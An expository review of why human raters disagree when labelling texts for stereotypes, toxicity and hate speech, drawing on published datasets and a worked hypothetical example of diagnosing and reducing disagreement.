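DETESTS-Dis, a Spanish dataset about immigration, avoids many of the faults in the early benchmarks because it uses comments that people really wrote. *Overview of DETESTS-Dis at IberLEF 2024* (Schmeisser-Nieto, Pastells and colleagues, 2024) describes its 12,111 texts, of which 6,762 are sentences from comments on news articles and 5,349 are tweets responding to racist hoaxes. The tweets are the Spanish part of a larger collection in three languages, presented in *Stereohoax* (Schmeisser-Nieto, Cignarella and colleagues, 2024).

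A linguistics researcher and two trained students labelled every text. They could see the rest of the thread and the headline or hoax that had prompted it, and they met weekly to discuss difficult cases. The guidelines defined a stereotype as a set of beliefs about another social group, formed by generalising a characteristic of an individual or part of the group to everyone in it. These beliefs didn't have to be widely held or harmful.

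Raters who found a stereotype also recorded whether it was explicit or implicit. An explicit stereotype, such as "Immigrants are thieves", should leave no room for doubt, while an implicit one requires inference. The guidelines' definition of the label therefore settled several of the questions above, but the raters still disagreed on about 16% of the texts in each half.

| | News comments | Tweets |
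|---|---|---|
| No rater found a stereotype | 3,963 | 3,249 |
| One rater did | 877 | 496 |
| Two raters did | 178 | 359 |
| All three did | 1,744 | 1,245 |
| Reported kappa, stereotype or not | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Reported kappa, implicit or not | 0.41 | 0.15 |

The vote counts don't suggest that stereotypes were harder to spot in news comments than in tweets, although the reported kappas (0.57 for news comments and 0.75 for tweets) do. Kappa calculated from the vote counts is 0.75 for tweets, as reported, but about 0.76 for news comments. The reported 0.57 may come from a smaller trial or an earlier stage of the work.

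In the news comments, cases where only one of the three raters saw a stereotype were about five times as common as cases where exactly two did. One rater may have had a lower cut-off or been quicker to draw inferences. The published dataset includes each rater's votes, so anyone with access could check whether the lone vote for a stereotype usually came from the same person.

Raters agreed much less about whether a stereotype was implicit. In the tweets, the majority marked about 21% of stereotypes as implicit. Raters who marked that share at random would agree about two thirds of the time, and raters with a kappa of 0.15 would agree only about 71% of the time. In the news comments, 81% of stereotypes were implicit, and agreement was better but still moderate.

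Schmeisser-Nieto and colleagues give "We will end up being a minority in our own country" as an example of an implicit stereotype, since it describes immigrants only through what will happen to everyone else. Their example of an explicit stereotype is a comment that a party nobody votes for is after "the vote of illegal immigrants". It is hard to say what trait this comment openly attributes to immigrants, so a careful rater might call the stereotype implicit or see none at all.

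It is also not always clear what a generalisation is about. Their example of a text with no stereotype says that all Muslim-majority countries are theocratic. The claim is sweeping and false, since Turkey has a secular constitution. It presumably doesn't count as a stereotype because it is about states, but some raters could read it as a claim about Muslims.

Implicit stereotypes can be both ambiguous and vague. Rosso and colleagues give the example "Quality immigrants", which could be sincere or sarcastic. Their scheme for types of implicitness includes labels for irony, world knowledge and dependence on earlier messages. But even when raters all understand the hint, they may disagree about how much of the stereotype the writer put into the text and how much the reader supplied.

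Disagreement about implicitness can also turn into disagreement about whether a stereotype is present. A rater who doesn't draw the inference will answer that the text contains no stereotype and never reach the question about implicitness. Automatic systems made a similar mistake in a competition based on the dataset, where even the best entry on implicitness classified a significant number of texts with implicit stereotypes as containing none.

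### Agreeing that there is a stereotype, but not which one

Raters may agree that a text contains a stereotype while having different stereotypes in mind. A yes-or-no label hides this, so Lo, Stranisci and colleagues (2025), in *Subjectivity in Stereotypes Against Migrants in Italian*, asked people to write down what they saw. Their dataset, Open-Stereotype, took six steps to build:

1. The team selected 1,022 Italian tweets and headlines that an earlier project had already labelled as containing stereotypes.
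2. Five language-technology researchers marked the words that conveyed a stereotype. Almost every text had two annotators.
3. For each marked passage, the annotator wrote the stereotype as a short sentence, such as "migrants are privileged". This produced 3,578 pairs of passages and sentences.
4. The team standardised the wording, which left 576 distinct stereotypes, and then kept the 248 that occurred more than once.
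5. Three annotators independently sorted these under ten labels of their own.
6. Each of the three merged the ten labels into five.

The three annotators, whom the paper calls Duck, Bear and Rhino, all used labels for danger and degradation. But Duck labelled "they are nomads" as "privileged", Bear as "different from us" and Rhino as "invader". When they merged their labels, Duck grouped criminals with deceivers, while Bear grouped criminals with dangerous people.

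Lo and colleagues conclude that people conceptualise stereotypes very subjectively. Their results support that, but don't show how often raters would disagree about whether a text contains a stereotype, because every text had already been judged to contain one and the paper reports no agreement coefficient. When three people invent their own headings, some of the differences will also be only in wording. For example, "loafers" and "lazy" may not reflect different views of migrants, even if the annotators used the words a little differently.

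The evidence about implicit stereotypes is indirect too, because the annotators had to mark words that conveyed a stereotype explicitly. In one tweet, the writer reports from a courtroom where 19 of 23 defendants were foreign and none of the 19 had turned up, and concludes that "they all come here to commit a crime". The sentences describing the stereotype in this example range from "foreigners commit crimes" to "immigrants are sneaky". If people describe an open accusation so differently, their descriptions would probably vary at least as much when it is only hinted at.

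Lo and colleagues also had Minerva, an Italian language model, choose among the three annotators' labels for each text. They ran it three times with the options in different orders, and its answer changed at least once for 68.6% of the texts. On the 248 texts where it chose a different annotator's label every time, it almost always chose the first option. Changes in a model's answers are therefore poor evidence that a text has several readings.

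### Prejudice and offence

In *Subjective Isms?*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argue that treating raters' disagreement about stereotypes as a matter of taste confuses offence with "isms" such as racism and sexism. Whether a text offends someone depends on that person, and only they can know how offended they are. But isms rely on stereotypes, which a culture forms collectively, so a belief that only one person holds isn't a stereotype.

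Researchers can catalogue a society's gender stereotypes without asking whether readers mind them. Cercas Curry and colleagues therefore hold that whether a statement contains a stereotype has a true answer, determined by the culture and time in which it is made. A rater may find "women need to be protected" gallant, but it still relies on a stereotype about women.

Raters disagree partly because some of them are really reporting how offended they are. Others may not want to call a statement sexist because they agree with it and don't want to be called sexist themselves. Some may lack the experience to recognise the stereotype. Cercas Curry and colleagues cite a study in which white raters were much worse than Black raters at identifying anti-Black racism. They recommend labelling offence separately, recruiting people with relevant expertise or experience, and asking raters whether a text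 "makes reference to stereotypes about a particular group".

This is persuasive about offence. A rater who reports offence and a rater who looks for a stereotype are using different criteria, and the suggested question specifies which to use. It also covers flattering stereotypes, which may offend nobody.

The question creates another difficulty, though, because people also refer to stereotypes to reject them. The sentence about the aunt refers to one, and so does "People assume I can't drive because I'm a woman." Cercas Curry and colleagues say that the presence of a stereotype determines whether a statement is hate speech. Taken literally, that would make the complaint about driving hate speech. They could avoid this by counting only stereotypes that the writer endorses, but raters would then also need to judge endorsement.

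A more serious objection is that a cultural definition doesn't guarantee a single answer for every text. Cercas Curry and colleagues compare isms to beauty, which they regard as culturally defined rather than subjective. But beauty has many borderline cases, even within one culture. They also concede that norms are "inherently fuzzy at the border" and that researchers who build these datasets often work near that border. Yet they conclude that differences between individual raters are symptoms of disagreement about offence and irrelevant to identifying isms, which doesn't follow if some of those differences come from the fuzzy border.

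In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), three raters for each of three Arabic dialects (Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan) labelled comments as sexist or not. All the raters were accurate on a set of clear cases, but they disagreed on 34.1% of the 6,731 comments in the final dataset. This is some evidence that they had different thresholds for sexism, as the paper suggests. But accuracy on clear cases doesn't show which threshold each rater used, and raters who share a dialect can still differ in gender, politics and experience, so they may instead have used different criteria. Either way, inattention or a failure to recognise obvious sexism probably doesn't explain disagreement on a third of the comments.

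Cercas Curry and colleagues could reply that some of these raters lacked the right experience. That may be true, but someone would have to identify the competent raters without just choosing those who gave the expected answers. Cercas Curry and colleagues acknowledge that belonging to the targeted group isn't always enough to make a rater competent, and that it may be impossible to know which characteristics a rater needs.

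Cultures also differ in their stereotypes. StereoDetect cites research that found stereotypes within a region differed from those prevalent in North America. Cercas Curry and colleagues say that whether a statement expresses a stereotype depends on where and when someone made it. But a rater often doesn't know where a comment comes from, and online the writer, the target and the readers may all live in different countries. A remark that repeats a familiar insult in Dhaka could look like one person's odd opinion in Madrid. If the labelling question doesn't specify whose culture counts, raters in the two cities can disagree and both be correct.

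## Finding out which source is at work

A three-to-two vote looks the same whether the raters read the comment differently, judged it by different criteria, drew the line in different places or just slipped. A dataset builder who wants to know which of these happened has to go back to raters and ask them more, preferably in this order:

1. Ask the same raters the same question again, to find slips and wavering.
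2. Ask them for their reasons, to get a guess at the cause.
3. Give them the fact that seems to be missing, to test whether the comment is ambiguous.
4. Have them rank the comment against others and then give them a cut-off, to separate vagueness from a difference in criteria.
5. Compare each rater's answers across comments, to check the result.

Suppose a builder has 1,000 comments from a neighbourhood forum. Five raters answered "Is this comment toxic?" for each one, and they split on 200. She picks 60 of the 200 at random and pays 40 new raters to label all 60, then to label them again two weeks later. Here are four of the comments:

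| Comment | Said yes the first time | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheers, that sorted it" | 1 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| "Send the whole lot back" | 18 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| "You clearly can't read a map" | 19 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| "This timetable is a fucking disgrace" | 20 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

### Asking the same raters again

Nearly everyone agrees that "Cheers, that sorted it" is harmless, so the original panel probably disagreed because one of its raters made a mistake. Nine of the 60 comments fit this pattern.

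The raters changed their answers most often on the remark about the map, 13 times out of 40. The builder had mixed in some plainly friendly and plainly vicious comments to check for carelessness, and the raters changed only 2% of their answers on those. Carelessness at that rate can't account for the 13 changes. The remark is probably close to many raters' cut-offs, so a small shift in mood or attention can change the answer.

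Raters are less consistent with themselves than most dataset builders assume. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025), 16 people labelled 50 items for each of four language tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. Earlier raters had disagreed on all the items. Overall, people repeated their own answer 74.2% of the time, and the most consistent rater did so 81.5% of the time.

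In the task on offensive tweets, people repeated their own answers 74.4% of the time and agreed with each other 68.3% of the time. Without lasting differences between people, the two figures would have been about equal. Two people disagreed in about 32% of cases. About 26 of those percentage points came from people's inconsistency with their own answers, and only about six from lasting differences. The split would probably be different for ordinary tweets, because these were chosen for being disputed.

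Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that self-consistency would also show why raters disagree. They proposed that raters who contradict each other but not themselves have different perspectives, while raters who also contradict themselves are probably facing an ambiguous or difficult item, or working carelessly. To test this, two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. Their agreement was low (kappa was 0.26 for the offensive tweets), and their categories didn't match the patterns of consistency.

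The proposal would also get some of the simplest cases wrong. The American and the Dutch rater who disagree about "William is such a Cheesehead!" would presumably each repeat their answer two weeks later, although the sentence is ambiguous. A rater with a firm criterion may still waver over a comment right at her cut-off. Asking raters again shows how much of the disagreement is unstable, but it doesn't explain the rest.

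### Asking for reasons

The builder next asks each rater to explain their answer in a sentence. For "Send the whole lot back", some raters mention faulty recycling bins and others mention immigrants. For the timetable remark, raters who said yes mention the swearing, while those who said no point out that it attacks nobody. For the map remark, both sides call it a put-down, but one side adds that it is very mild.

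These answers suggest a different cause for each comment, but people can make up a reason after choosing a label. Asking them to mark words would tell her even less, as the highlighted-word test on HateXplain showed.

One check is to have raters explain their labels and then judge the explanations later. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs, and explained each answer. Two months later, the same four reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. A rater who rejects their own explanation probably made a mistake the first time, while one who accepts explanations for two conflicting labels can see that both are reasonable.

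### Supplying the missing fact

If the builder can find the original thread, she can show it to the raters and see whether they still disagree. But agreement would not prove that ambiguity caused the original disagreement. Telling raters that the remark about the map was a joke between old friends might make nearly all of them say no because it turns a borderline insult into a very mild one.

A better test is to split the 40 raters at random and give each half a different version of the missing fact:

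| Comment | Context given to one half | Yes | Context given to the other half | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Send the whole lot back" | a post about faulty bins | 0 of 20 | a post about refugees | 19 of 20 |
| "You clearly can't read a map" | a reply to a close friend | 6 of 20 | a reply to a stranger | 12 of 20 |
| "This timetable is a fucking disgrace" | written by a passenger | 10 of 20 | written by a bus driver | 10 of 20 |

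On "Send the whole lot back", each half of the raters is almost unanimous, but the two halves give opposite answers. The comment has two readings, and the missing fact determines which is right. On the map, the context changes how many raters say yes, but both halves remain split. On the timetable, the context makes no difference. Both halves answer at the same time, so ordinary wavering should affect them about equally.

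This test works even if the original thread is gone, because the contexts can be invented. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) suggests paying workers to write hypothetical contexts for ambiguous items.

If raters still disagree after being given an extra fact, that shows only that this fact didn't settle the disagreement. A parent comment, for example, rarely shows who wrote the reply. In the invented dataset, 11 of the 51 comments still in dispute follow the same pattern as "Send the whole lot back", which leaves 40 others.

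### Ranking comments and stating a cut-off

For the remaining comments, the builder asks raters how bad each one is compared with the four insults that Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev judged. Of the 40 raters, 36 place the remark about the map between "That's a silly question" and "You're useless at this". They agree on how bad it is and disagree only on whether it is bad enough to count as toxic, so the label is vague.

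Eighteen raters place the comment about the timetable below "That's a silly question" because it isn't aimed at a person. Seventeen place it above "You're useless at this" because it contains the worst language, and the other five put it in between. These raters are using different criteria, so the label is ambiguous.

Ranking should come before any new rule because a clear rule can end a disagreement whatever its cause. If the builder ruled that swearing at objects doesn't count, the raters would agree on the timetable example, but only because she had chosen a criterion for them.

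She can test the cut-off alone by giving an example instead of a definition: "Answer yes if the comment is at least as bad as 'You're useless at this'." The number of raters who call the map remark toxic falls from 19 to 3. For the timetable, it falls only from 20 to 17, because raters still have to decide for themselves what makes one comment worse than another.

Sixteen of the 40 comments behave like the map and 17 like the timetable. The other seven show some of both patterns or no clear pattern.

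### Checking the joint pattern

The builder can check these conclusions against the yes-or-no answers she already has. The table compares answers to the map remark with answers to a harsher version of it, "You're too thick to read a map", and with answers to the timetable comment.

| Raters who said yes to | Map and harsher insult | Map and timetable |
|---|---|---|
| both | 18 | 9 |
| the map remark only | 1 | 10 |
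| the other comment only | 12 | 11 |
| neither | 9 | 10 |

With one exception, every rater who said yes to the insult with fewer yes answers also said yes to the other, as one would expect if raters differ only in their cut-offs. Their answers on the map and the timetable are almost unrelated. Nine raters said yes to both, and about 9.5 would have done so if the two answers were independent.

Random answers would look like that too, so the builder needs to check whether the split over the timetable comment follows a pattern. She looks at another comment that swears at an object, "Whoever cares, this app is shit". Of the 20 raters who called the timetable comment toxic, 17 also call this one toxic, compared with three of the other 20. Mostly the same people object to the swearing in both comments, so they seem to have a criterion. Forty raters are enough for simple comparisons like these,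 but far too few to fit the mixture model.

| Main cause of the split | Comments |
|---|---|
| Slip by the original panel | 9 |
| Ambiguous comment | 11 |
| Ambiguous label (different criteria) | 17 |
| Vague label (different cut-offs) | 16 |
| Mixed or unclear | 7 |

These counts are rough estimates for all 200 disputed comments. Differences in criteria caused 28% of the splits in the sample, but the figure for the full set could easily be anywhere from 19% to 38%.

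### Judging the cause from the text alone

Most published counts of the causes of disagreement come from a quicker method, in which an expert reads the disputed texts and decides what probably went wrong. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, did this for 2,574 tweets about COVID-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter. Five crowd workers had labelled each tweet offensive or not, and a linguist then assigned a cause to each split:

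| Cause | Tweets split 3–2 | Tweets split 4–1 | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity (personal bias, swearing, threats) | 996 | 703 | 66% |
| Ambiguity (such as sarcasm, metaphor and reported speech) | 302 | 201 | 20% |
| Missing information | 218 | 142 | 14% |
| Sloppy annotation | 2 | 10 | 0.5% |

"Ambiguity" and "missing information" both count as ambiguity in the wider sense that labelling needs, and together they account for about a third of the tweets. But the other two thirds aren't all vagueness. For the tweet "2nd wave about to be a bitch", in the swearing category, raters probably disagree about whether swearing at a pandemic counts, as they did about the timetable. The linguist also gave about 40% of the tweets more than one cause, and the table includes only the most likely one. The most common combination was subjectivity with missing information.

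A second linguist sorted 200 of the tweets and agreed moderately with the first (kappa was 0.59). Some categories were hard to apply because nobody knew who the original raters were. Sandri and colleagues inferred personal bias from the topic, reasoning that raters are likely to be biased about a divisive subject. That is plausible, but it means the 66% partly reflects how many of the tweets were about politics.

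The tiny number of sloppy labels is also misleading, because an expert can recognise a slip only when the right answer is obvious. A misclick on a borderline tweet looks just like an honest disagreement. Abercrombie and colleagues took 50 offensive tweets from the same collection, and their raters changed about a quarter of their answers. Those raters were different people, though, and the original project had strict quality control, which Sandri and colleagues think explains the low figure.

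Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025), in *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, found more apparent mistakes. They had master's students in data science, most of them from Eastern Europe, relabel 1,983 Wikipedia comments from a well-known toxicity competition run by Jigsaw, a Google company. Then they examined 60 comments that three students had called toxic and two had not. They listed every factor that seemed relevant, so a comment can appear in several rows:

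| Factor | Comments (of 60) |
|---|---|
| Open to opinion whether it is an insult | 41 |
| Aimed at something other than a person | 12 |
| Clearly toxic or clearly not | 11 |
| Toxic words in a quotation | 5 |
| Lack of context | 4 |

In one comment, a Wikipedia editor calls another editor's edits "ridiculous". Readers may disagree about how insulting that is, or about whether insulting someone's edits insults the person. The 41 doubtful insults therefore probably reflect differences in criteria as well as vagueness.

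Pachinger and colleagues had chosen mild comments, leaving out any that the competition's raters had put in a more severe category, so borderline insults were bound to be common. Their count for lack of context is also probably too low, because someone who reads a comment without its context can miss a second meaning as easily as the raters did.

Taxonomies are also hard to compare because they use the same words for different things. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. They divide the problems into error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the rater's identity. They use "ambiguity" for instructions that give too little information and "impossibility" for items that give too little. Neither their taxonomy nor Sandri and colleagues' has a separate category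 for an unsettled cut-off.

Raters can lose pay when the source of their disagreement is misidentified. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which managers took low agreement as a sign of bad work and refused to pay large numbers of raters, although the task was more likely to be at fault.

### How raters' identities and values come in

Raters' backgrounds and values usually affect labels by making one reading more likely, changing the criterion or moving the cut-off, so they aren't really a rival explanation to ambiguity and vagueness. The exception is a rater who knows the facts, understands the rule and ignores it because they think it is wrong. A builder can detect this by asking raters both what the guidelines require and what they themselves think.

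Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, give the clearest evidence that groups of raters use different cut-offs. They analysed about 500,000 ratings by 16,221 Americans, who said how toxic each comment was and then whether a website should remove it. For the same comments, women asked for removal 33% of the time and men 30%. Asian raters asked for it most often, at 39%. Yet women didn't rate the comments as more toxic than men did, and Asian raters didn't rate them as more toxic than white raters did. Women and Asian raters seem to have required less toxicity before asking for removal, although they may also have considered other things, such as free speech.

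Differences in where raters set the cut-off for toxicity can't explain all the effects of their attitudes. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) describes a 2022 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues in which more conservative raters found anti-Black statements less toxic than other raters did, but found posts in African American English more toxic. A stricter or laxer cut-off would have moved both sets of ratings in the same direction. The conservative raters may have been less familiar with the dialect and so read the posts as more hostile, or they may have given more weight to rude wording and less to racism, and the ratings alone don't show which.

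Attitudes that seem related can also have opposite effects. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) reports that raters with more authoritarian attitudes labelled more texts sexist, while raters who scored higher on social dominance (a preference for some groups to rank above others) labelled fewer.

Raters who belong to the group that a comment is about are sometimes stricter than outsiders and sometimes more lenient. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than insiders to content about Asian people, but higher ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Some outsiders may have mistaken friendly talk within a group for abuse, as people do with reclaimed slurs.

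Researchers disagree about how much rater demographics explain. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, surveyed more than 120 works and found that group differences appear mainly in socially charged tasks such as toxicity, and much less consistently in tasks such as judging word similarity. Even for hate speech, the associations can be weak. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers posts about US elections, Cramér's V between raters' ideology and their hate-speech labels was only 0.17.

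*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation in sexism labels to differences between tweets, and the other 8% to demographics and unexplained error together. Raters' backgrounds could still explain much of their disagreement, because much of the variation in such a dataset is between tweets that nearly everyone calls sexist and tweets that hardly anyone does. In the same data, the majority label among women matched the majority label among men only 74% of the time, though some of the mismatches may be due to chance.

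Raters' backgrounds matter more when researchers look only at sharply divided items. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) tested which groups could explain polarised toxicity and hate-speech labels. It found a link to ethnicity in all but one of its datasets and a consistent link to gender.

Maurer and colleagues' analysis helps reconcile these results. They used four datasets of harmful language and accounted for some raters being stricter and some comments worse than others. In two of the datasets, no rater trait had a clear effect by itself. But in one of those two, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters', and in the other, the difference between age groups depended on raters' politics. Background may therefore matter a lot for some comments and hardly at all for most, as the Flemish study of age and everyday categories also found.

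These patterns may not carry over to new raters. When Maurer and colleagues split one dataset's raters into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. Most builders can't look for such effects in existing data, because more than half of the hate-speech datasets surveyed in *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) report nothing about their raters' demographics, and only three report political leanings.

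### Judgment Sieve

Chen and Zhang designed a system, Judgment Sieve, that chooses a remedy for each item from the way people rate it. Instead of a single score, each rater marks a range on a scale, covering every score they would accept. The system then calculates two numbers:

- "Ambiguity" is the average width of the ranges.
- "Disagreement" is how much less the ranges overlap than ranges of the same widths would if placed at random.

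Highly ambiguous items get more context. Items with high disagreement go to a small group of people, who discuss their ratings and write a guideline for similar cases.

Chen and Zhang tried this on 50 Wikipedia comments, rated for toxicity, and 50 word pairs, rated for similarity. Different workers rated the items with no help, with context, and with the new guidelines. The context for each comment was its parent comment. Each item got about five ratings in each condition.

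| Items and remedy | Toxicity | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Most ambiguous 10%, given context | ambiguity fell 25.7% | ambiguity fell 21.4% |
| Most disputed 10%, given guidelines | disagreement fell 11.2% | disagreement fell 22.2% |

The test was small, since ten per cent of 50 is only five items. Some of them probably scored high by luck, so their scores would tend to fall when new workers rated them, even without a remedy. This effect can't easily explain the whole result, because the other remedy also involved new workers and didn't produce a significant fall.

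Giving every toxicity comment its context reduced average ambiguity but raised average disagreement by 3.5%, an increase that was not significant at the level Chen and Zhang had set. They then simulated choosing a remedy for each item. Both averages fell, but not significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that matching remedies to items works better than leaving the items unchanged.

Chen and Zhang's contrast also differs from the one between ambiguity and vagueness. They use "ambiguity" to mean uncertainty within each rater and "disagreement" to mean a difference between raters. Suppose an American is sure that the Cheesehead sentence deserves between 0 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a Dutch rater is sure it deserves between 0.8 and 0.9. Both ranges are narrow and they don't overlap, so the system would tend to treat the sentence as a case of disagreement and send it for discussion,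 when the raters need a fact about William instead.

Discussion can also clarify an ambiguous label. One group wrote the guideline "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic", which settles a criterion for toxicity but doesn't set a cut-off. Another guideline says that condescending statements are likely to be toxic, which leaves raters to decide how condescending a statement must be to count as toxic.

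The ranges still help with diagnosis because they show whether raters know they are unsure. If everyone marks a wide range in the same place, the builder should look for missing context or a borderline case. If confident raters mark different places, she should ask what each thinks the comment means.

### What different datasets can show

A builder who plans to look for causes has to collect the right data from the start. Chew and colleagues treat a label as a measurement, like a reading from an imperfect instrument, and separate the influences on it. In their model, the answer that rater i gives to item j on occasion t depends on

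μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i and σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the interpretation of item j that raters share, and δ_ij is rater i's lasting departure from it. The term β_j is the item's difficulty for everyone, and ρ_i is the rater's general tendency across items, such as strictness. The term σ_ijt covers whatever changes from one occasion to the next, such as tiredness.

If each rater answers each item only once, nobody can separate δ_ij from σ_ijt, because a surprising answer might be a considered opinion or a slip. Repeating the question helps to separate them, but δ_ij still combines differences in readings, criteria and cut-offs. In one of Chew and colleagues' illustrations, two raters consistently disagree about "You're being ridiculous" because they have different thresholds for offensiveness. This disagreement counts as δ_ij, as would one over the meaning of "Cheesehead".

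| What the builder has | What she can estimate | What she still can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| One majority label per item | Nothing about disagreement | Any of the causes |
| Vote counts without rater IDs | How disputed each item is | Any of the causes |
| Answers with rater IDs, many items per rater | How strict each rater is overall | Slips from unusual opinions |
| The same, with some questions repeated later | How much disagreement lasts | Readings, criteria and cut-offs |
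| Many raters who all judged the same items | Whether raters share a ranking | Different criteria from different readings |
| Different contexts given to raters at random | Whether those facts change the label | The effect of facts she didn't supply |
| Raters' backgrounds and attitudes | Which groups differ, and on which items | Why the groups differ |

Asking raters the same question again takes little effort but is rarely done. Abercrombie and colleagues searched a library of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 relevant ones that reported how consistently raters agreed with themselves. One of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed seemed surprised by the idea: "Like, check over your own work?"

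Even with repeated answers, the result depends on what the builder counts as an error. Chew and colleagues first counted a label as wrong if it differed from the consensus, and error rates varied more between items than between raters (the standard deviations were 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When they counted a label as wrong only if the rater who gave it later rejected it, error rates varied more between raters (1.19) than between items (0.05). They take this as evidence that lasting differences between people explain the disagreement more than difficult items do. But the second analysis measures how often raters took back their own labels, so a large difference between raters could mean that some were more careless, or more willing to admit a mistake, and with only four raters it is hard to tell.

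## Supplying the missing information or drawing the line

In the neighbourhood forum example, 40 raters split almost evenly over each of three comments, for three different reasons. Suppose the builder tries to fix this by rewriting her question, "Is this comment toxic?", in two ways:

- Version A: "Read the post that this comment answers. Is the comment likely to hurt the person or group it is about?"
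- Version B: "Is this comment at least as bad as 'You're useless at this'?"

Version A supplies context and names a criterion, while version B sets the cut-off that she tested earlier.

| Comment | Cause of the split | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Send the whole lot back" | ambiguous comment | settled, because the post is about either bins or refugees | still split |
| "This timetable is a fucking disgrace" | ambiguous label | settled, because it isn't about a person or group | still split |
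| "You clearly can't read a map" | vague label | still split | settled, because nearly everyone finds it milder than the example |

Under version A, raters who agree that the map remark would sting a little must still decide whether that counts as hurt. Version B doesn't specify whether the writer meant bins or refugees, and it has no criterion for the timetable.

To get one answer for all three comments, the builder needs context, a criterion and a cut-off. She should choose the criterion before the cut-off, because she can't decide how much is enough until she knows what she is measuring.

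### Making the text clearer

The obvious remedy for an ambiguous comment is to show raters its context, but context takes time to collect, and builders rarely know in advance which facts will matter. Chen and Zhang therefore recommend collecting it only for items that raters find ambiguous. Moderators, for example, could say what information would settle a case and have someone look for it in the site's logs. Chen and Zhang also warn that too much context can exhaust raters and that misleading context can lead to bad decisions.

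If a single word is ambiguous, the dataset builder can specify the intended sense. Chen and Zhang did this in their word-similarity task by adding an example sentence for each word, such as "He sat on the bank of the river." If a word had several senses, they picked one at random. This does no harm with word pairs, which have no author, but a comment in a toxicity dataset has a writer whose meaning the note can get wrong. A note defining "fag" as a cigarette will make raters agree even if the writer meant the slur.

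A builder can also rewrite the text. In *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried this on summaries of amateur short stories. Raters judged whether each summary sentence was faithful to the story, and they often disagreed for good reasons. For example, one summary described an alien abduction, although the story never calls its strange figures aliens.

Subbiah and colleagues found four kinds of ambiguity in these sentences:

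1. The wording only partly matches the story's.
2. The sentence assumes a minor detail.
3. The sentence skips a step in how one event caused another.
4. The sentence states outright something that the story's author left open on purpose.

The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the sentences to remove such problems. All three raters agreed on 36% of the original sentences and 57% of the rewritten ones.

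The published percentages imply that this comparison covered only 44 original sentences and 47 rewritten ones, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 41 points. Rewriting also corrected mistakes. The share of sentences that most raters judged faithful was 20% for the originals and 89% for the rewritten ones, so some of the extra agreement may come from replacing doubtful sentences with plainly true ones. A separate test gives firmer evidence that ambiguity affects agreement. When a model wrote versions of the sentences with ambiguities added or removed, all three raters agreed on 27% of the ambiguous versions and 56% of the clear ones.

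Rewriting suits text that the dataset builder invented, such as the sentence pairs in stereotype benchmarks, but is much less useful for comments that people really posted. "Send the refugees back" is easier to label than "Send the whole lot back", but a filter trained on comments like the first will still have to classify comments like the second.

### Making the label clearer

When the label is ambiguous, the builder can name one criterion, as version A does, or ask about several separately. For the timetable comment, she could ask "Does it contain swearing?" and "Does it attack a person or group?" Nearly everyone would answer yes to the first and no to the second. Different users of the dataset can then choose which answer matters to them without paying raters again.

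Khurana and colleagues designed their 2022 criteria for hate speech to be adjusted in this way. The builder goes through the five criteria and, for each, decides what to include, what to exclude and what to leave open. Some of the choices are easy to overlook:

- **Target groups.** Belgian criminal law protects groups defined by language, but Dutch law doesn't.
- **Dominance.** A definition can treat attacks on a society's dominant group like any others, ignore them, or count only the worst, such as calls for violence.
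- **Speaker.** A definition can exempt people who reclaim a slur for their own group, or allow artists and politicians more freedom than others.
- **Negative reference.** "They should lock you up!" is a threat, but it becomes hate speech only if something in the comment, such as a slur, connects it to the person's group.

Choosing a criterion can create a need for more context. If the definition exempts people who reclaim a slur, raters need to know who wrote the comment, but Khurana and colleagues point out that researchers often have only the text. A dataset builder who can't identify the speakers should probably choose a criterion that doesn't depend on them. Otherwise, raters will understand the label but won't be able to tell whether it applies to many of the comments.

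Khurana and colleagues think a clear definition can confine disagreement to borderline cases but can't end it. They note that even courts struggle to interpret hate-speech law consistently. We would expect some disagreement to remain if the criteria mostly remove ambiguity rather than vagueness. Two raters who agree that only negative references to a protected group count as hate speech may still disagree about whether "Belgians are all a bit dishonest" is negative enough.

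### Drawing the line

To settle a vague label, the builder has to tell raters how much is enough for the label to apply. A number alone doesn't help much, because "at least four out of seven" depends on what each rater counts as a four. An example such as "You're useless at this" gives everyone the same point of comparison, and a few worked cases just above and just below the line help more.

Chen and Zhang put examples on the rating scale. They chose five comments that were evenly spaced in toxicity and had drawn the least disagreement from earlier raters, and their raters placed each new comment among these. Their remedy for disputed comments is discussion, but they cite earlier work in which discussion failed because the context was missing, and raters can't agree on a cut-off for a comment if they don't know what the comment means.

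With a graded scale and no cut-off, raters say how toxic each comment is, and users of the dataset decide where "toxic" begins. A children's site and a political forum can then apply different cut-offs to the same ratings. The drawback is that raters may interpret the grades differently, so one may choose "somewhat toxic" and another "very toxic" for a comment they consider equally toxic.

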